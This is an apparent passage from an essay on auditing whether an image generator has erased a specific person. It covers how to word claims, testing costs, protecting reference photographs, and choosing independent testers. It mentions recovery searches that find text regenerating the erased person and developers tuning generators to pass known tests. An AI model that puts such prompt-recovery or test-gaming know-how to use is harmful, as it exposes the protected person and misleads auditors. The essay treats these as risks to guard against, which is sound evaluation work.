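1. "In 1,000 pictures that version 4.1 made from English prompts with Person 17's name, blind reviewers did not recognise her."
2. "With 95% confidence, English prompts of the kind tested that contain Person 17's name give a recognisable likeness in fewer than 4 in 1,000 pictures from version 4.1."
3. "With 95% confidence, English prompts of the kinds tested, with or without Person 17's name, give a recognisable likeness in fewer than 13 in 1,000 pictures from version 4.1. Someone with access to the weights can still find text that produces her."

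The broadest wording needs its second sentence, because without it readers might assume that the test found no way to bring her back. "Version 4.1 can no longer generate Person 17" would be false, because the search produced her 12 times. "We have removed Person 17 from our generator" would be a worse overstatement, since the search suggests that the generator retains some of what it learned about her. "Our method erases people" would generalise from one person to everybody.

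If the company keeps the weights private, ordinary users can't run that search, and the result may be good enough for her. If it plans to publish the weights, it has more work to do.

### The cost to small developers

The named prompts and captions in this example require about 27,000 pictures, mostly of control women. A graphics card that makes one every two seconds would take about 15 hours. Five reviewers who each spend ten seconds on each of roughly 300 pictures would need about four hours in total. Finding reviewers and control people, and paying a laboratory, would probably cost more than the computing.

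A company can share some of this work between requests. If it erases 30 people in one update, the tester can use the same control pictures from the new version for several people with similar backgrounds, but must still compare those pictures with each person's own photographs.

A small developer can also run fewer tests and make a narrower claim. If the judge finds the person in none of 100 test pictures, the developer can report an upper limit of about 3% on how often the person appears, before correcting for the judge's errors. A developer doesn't have to pay for recovery tests to make a claim about ordinary prompts.

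IAPP's *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* argues that retraining, the far more expensive option, is usually the wrong response to one person's request, but acknowledges that regulators have not tested this position in enforcement. It distinguishes between removing a record's influence on an existing model and leaving the record out of future models. A company that has only left someone's record out of future models should not claim to have erased that person from its current generator.

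### Photographs of someone who asked to be forgotten

Testing whether a person has been erased requires photographs of her, even though she wanted the developer to have less of her data. EU law gives special protection to biometric data that can identify someone, and a new collection of reference photographs could leak. Keeping a permanent file on her face to prove the erasure would also go against what she wanted.

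However, she can choose to supply photographs without the company keeping the old ones. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* suggests that a person could provide an image to help a developer identify them in its data. It also says that a developer who can't identify people in its training data need not keep the data just to answer their requests.

Shrishak describes a form of unlearning in which the person extracts the relevant features from their images on their own device and sends only those instead of the photographs. A face embedding sent this way is still sensitive, because Arc2Face can generate a recognisable face from it.

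A better arrangement would be to send the generated pictures to her. A program on her computer could compare them with her photographs and return only the similarity scores. People who already know her could review the highest-scoring pictures, so the laboratory would not need to show her photographs to strangers. She could keep the photographs to test the next update, or refuse another test. If she refused, the developer would have to say that the result applies only to the old version.

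This arrangement makes her responsible for part of the test, which not everyone will want. A reasonable alternative is for a laboratory to hold the photographs briefly, keep them from the developer and delete them afterwards.

### Exposure and tuning to the test

A published report could draw attention to the person it is meant to protect. Even if it didn't name her, a report on a physiotherapist of Indian descent who once modelled for stock photographs would identify her to many people. The public version should leave out her job and describe her demographic group broadly. She and the regulator can have the full version.

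Giving the version number creates another risk. Shrishak warns that anyone who can query a model before and after an unlearning request may be able to work out whose data the developer deleted. A report on version 4.1 shows users which two versions to compare. Erasing people in batches makes it harder to connect a report with a particular person, but doesn't hide that the batch exists.

Testers should not publish text that makes the generator produce the erased person again, because others could use it to make more pictures of that person. They can publish the number of searches that found such text and give the text itself to the developer. The Genμ organisers set a useful precedent by releasing prompts but no images, a choice Vatsa attributes to ethical and legal compliance.

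A developer that knew the exact prompts and recognisers could also train its generator to pass the test, with no benefit outside it. Genμ teams had both the prompts and the scoring script for the online stage. A laboratory can make this harder by publishing the kinds of prompt it uses but keeping the exact wording secret, and by using one recogniser that the developer doesn't know about. Human reviewers are also harder to tune against than a public model.

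Secret tests are harder for outsiders to check, so the laboratory could release each set of prompts when it retires the set, as long as the prompts don't identify anyone. Some tuning to the tests is also welcome, because people who asked for erasure benefit if developers work harder on the nicknames and descriptions they know testers will try.

### Who should run the test

Developers know their generators best and can test them most cheaply, but even honest developers have a reason to prefer a recogniser that misses weak likenesses. In a case like Jess Asato's, xAI would have an interest in testing its own measures less strictly than Asato would want.

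An outside tester can also have conflicts of interest. A laboratory that depends on developers for income may not want a reputation for failing them. Academic organisers may be comparing their own methods with others, as with FADE. The organisers of the 2025 U&ME workshop and challenge included a Meta researcher, and the funders included Meta and India's government AI programme (U&ME Workshop, 2025). These connections aren't evidence that anyone influenced the scores, but a tester of commercial generators should declare any like them.

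For a low-risk claim about a name, the developer could run the test and keep the pictures, scores and settings for a regulator to check. The EDPB allows both internal and external audits. If the weights are public, or people have already used the generator to abuse someone, an independent laboratory should run the test. The developer could pay for it, but the regulator or the target person should choose the laboratory from an approved list.

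The laboratory also has to check that it is testing what the public uses. If the weights are downloadable, it can compare their digital fingerprint with that of the files it received. For a hosted service, it should make at least some of the pictures through ordinary accounts, without telling the developer which accounts, because a company could apply stricter filters to an account it knows belongs to a tester.
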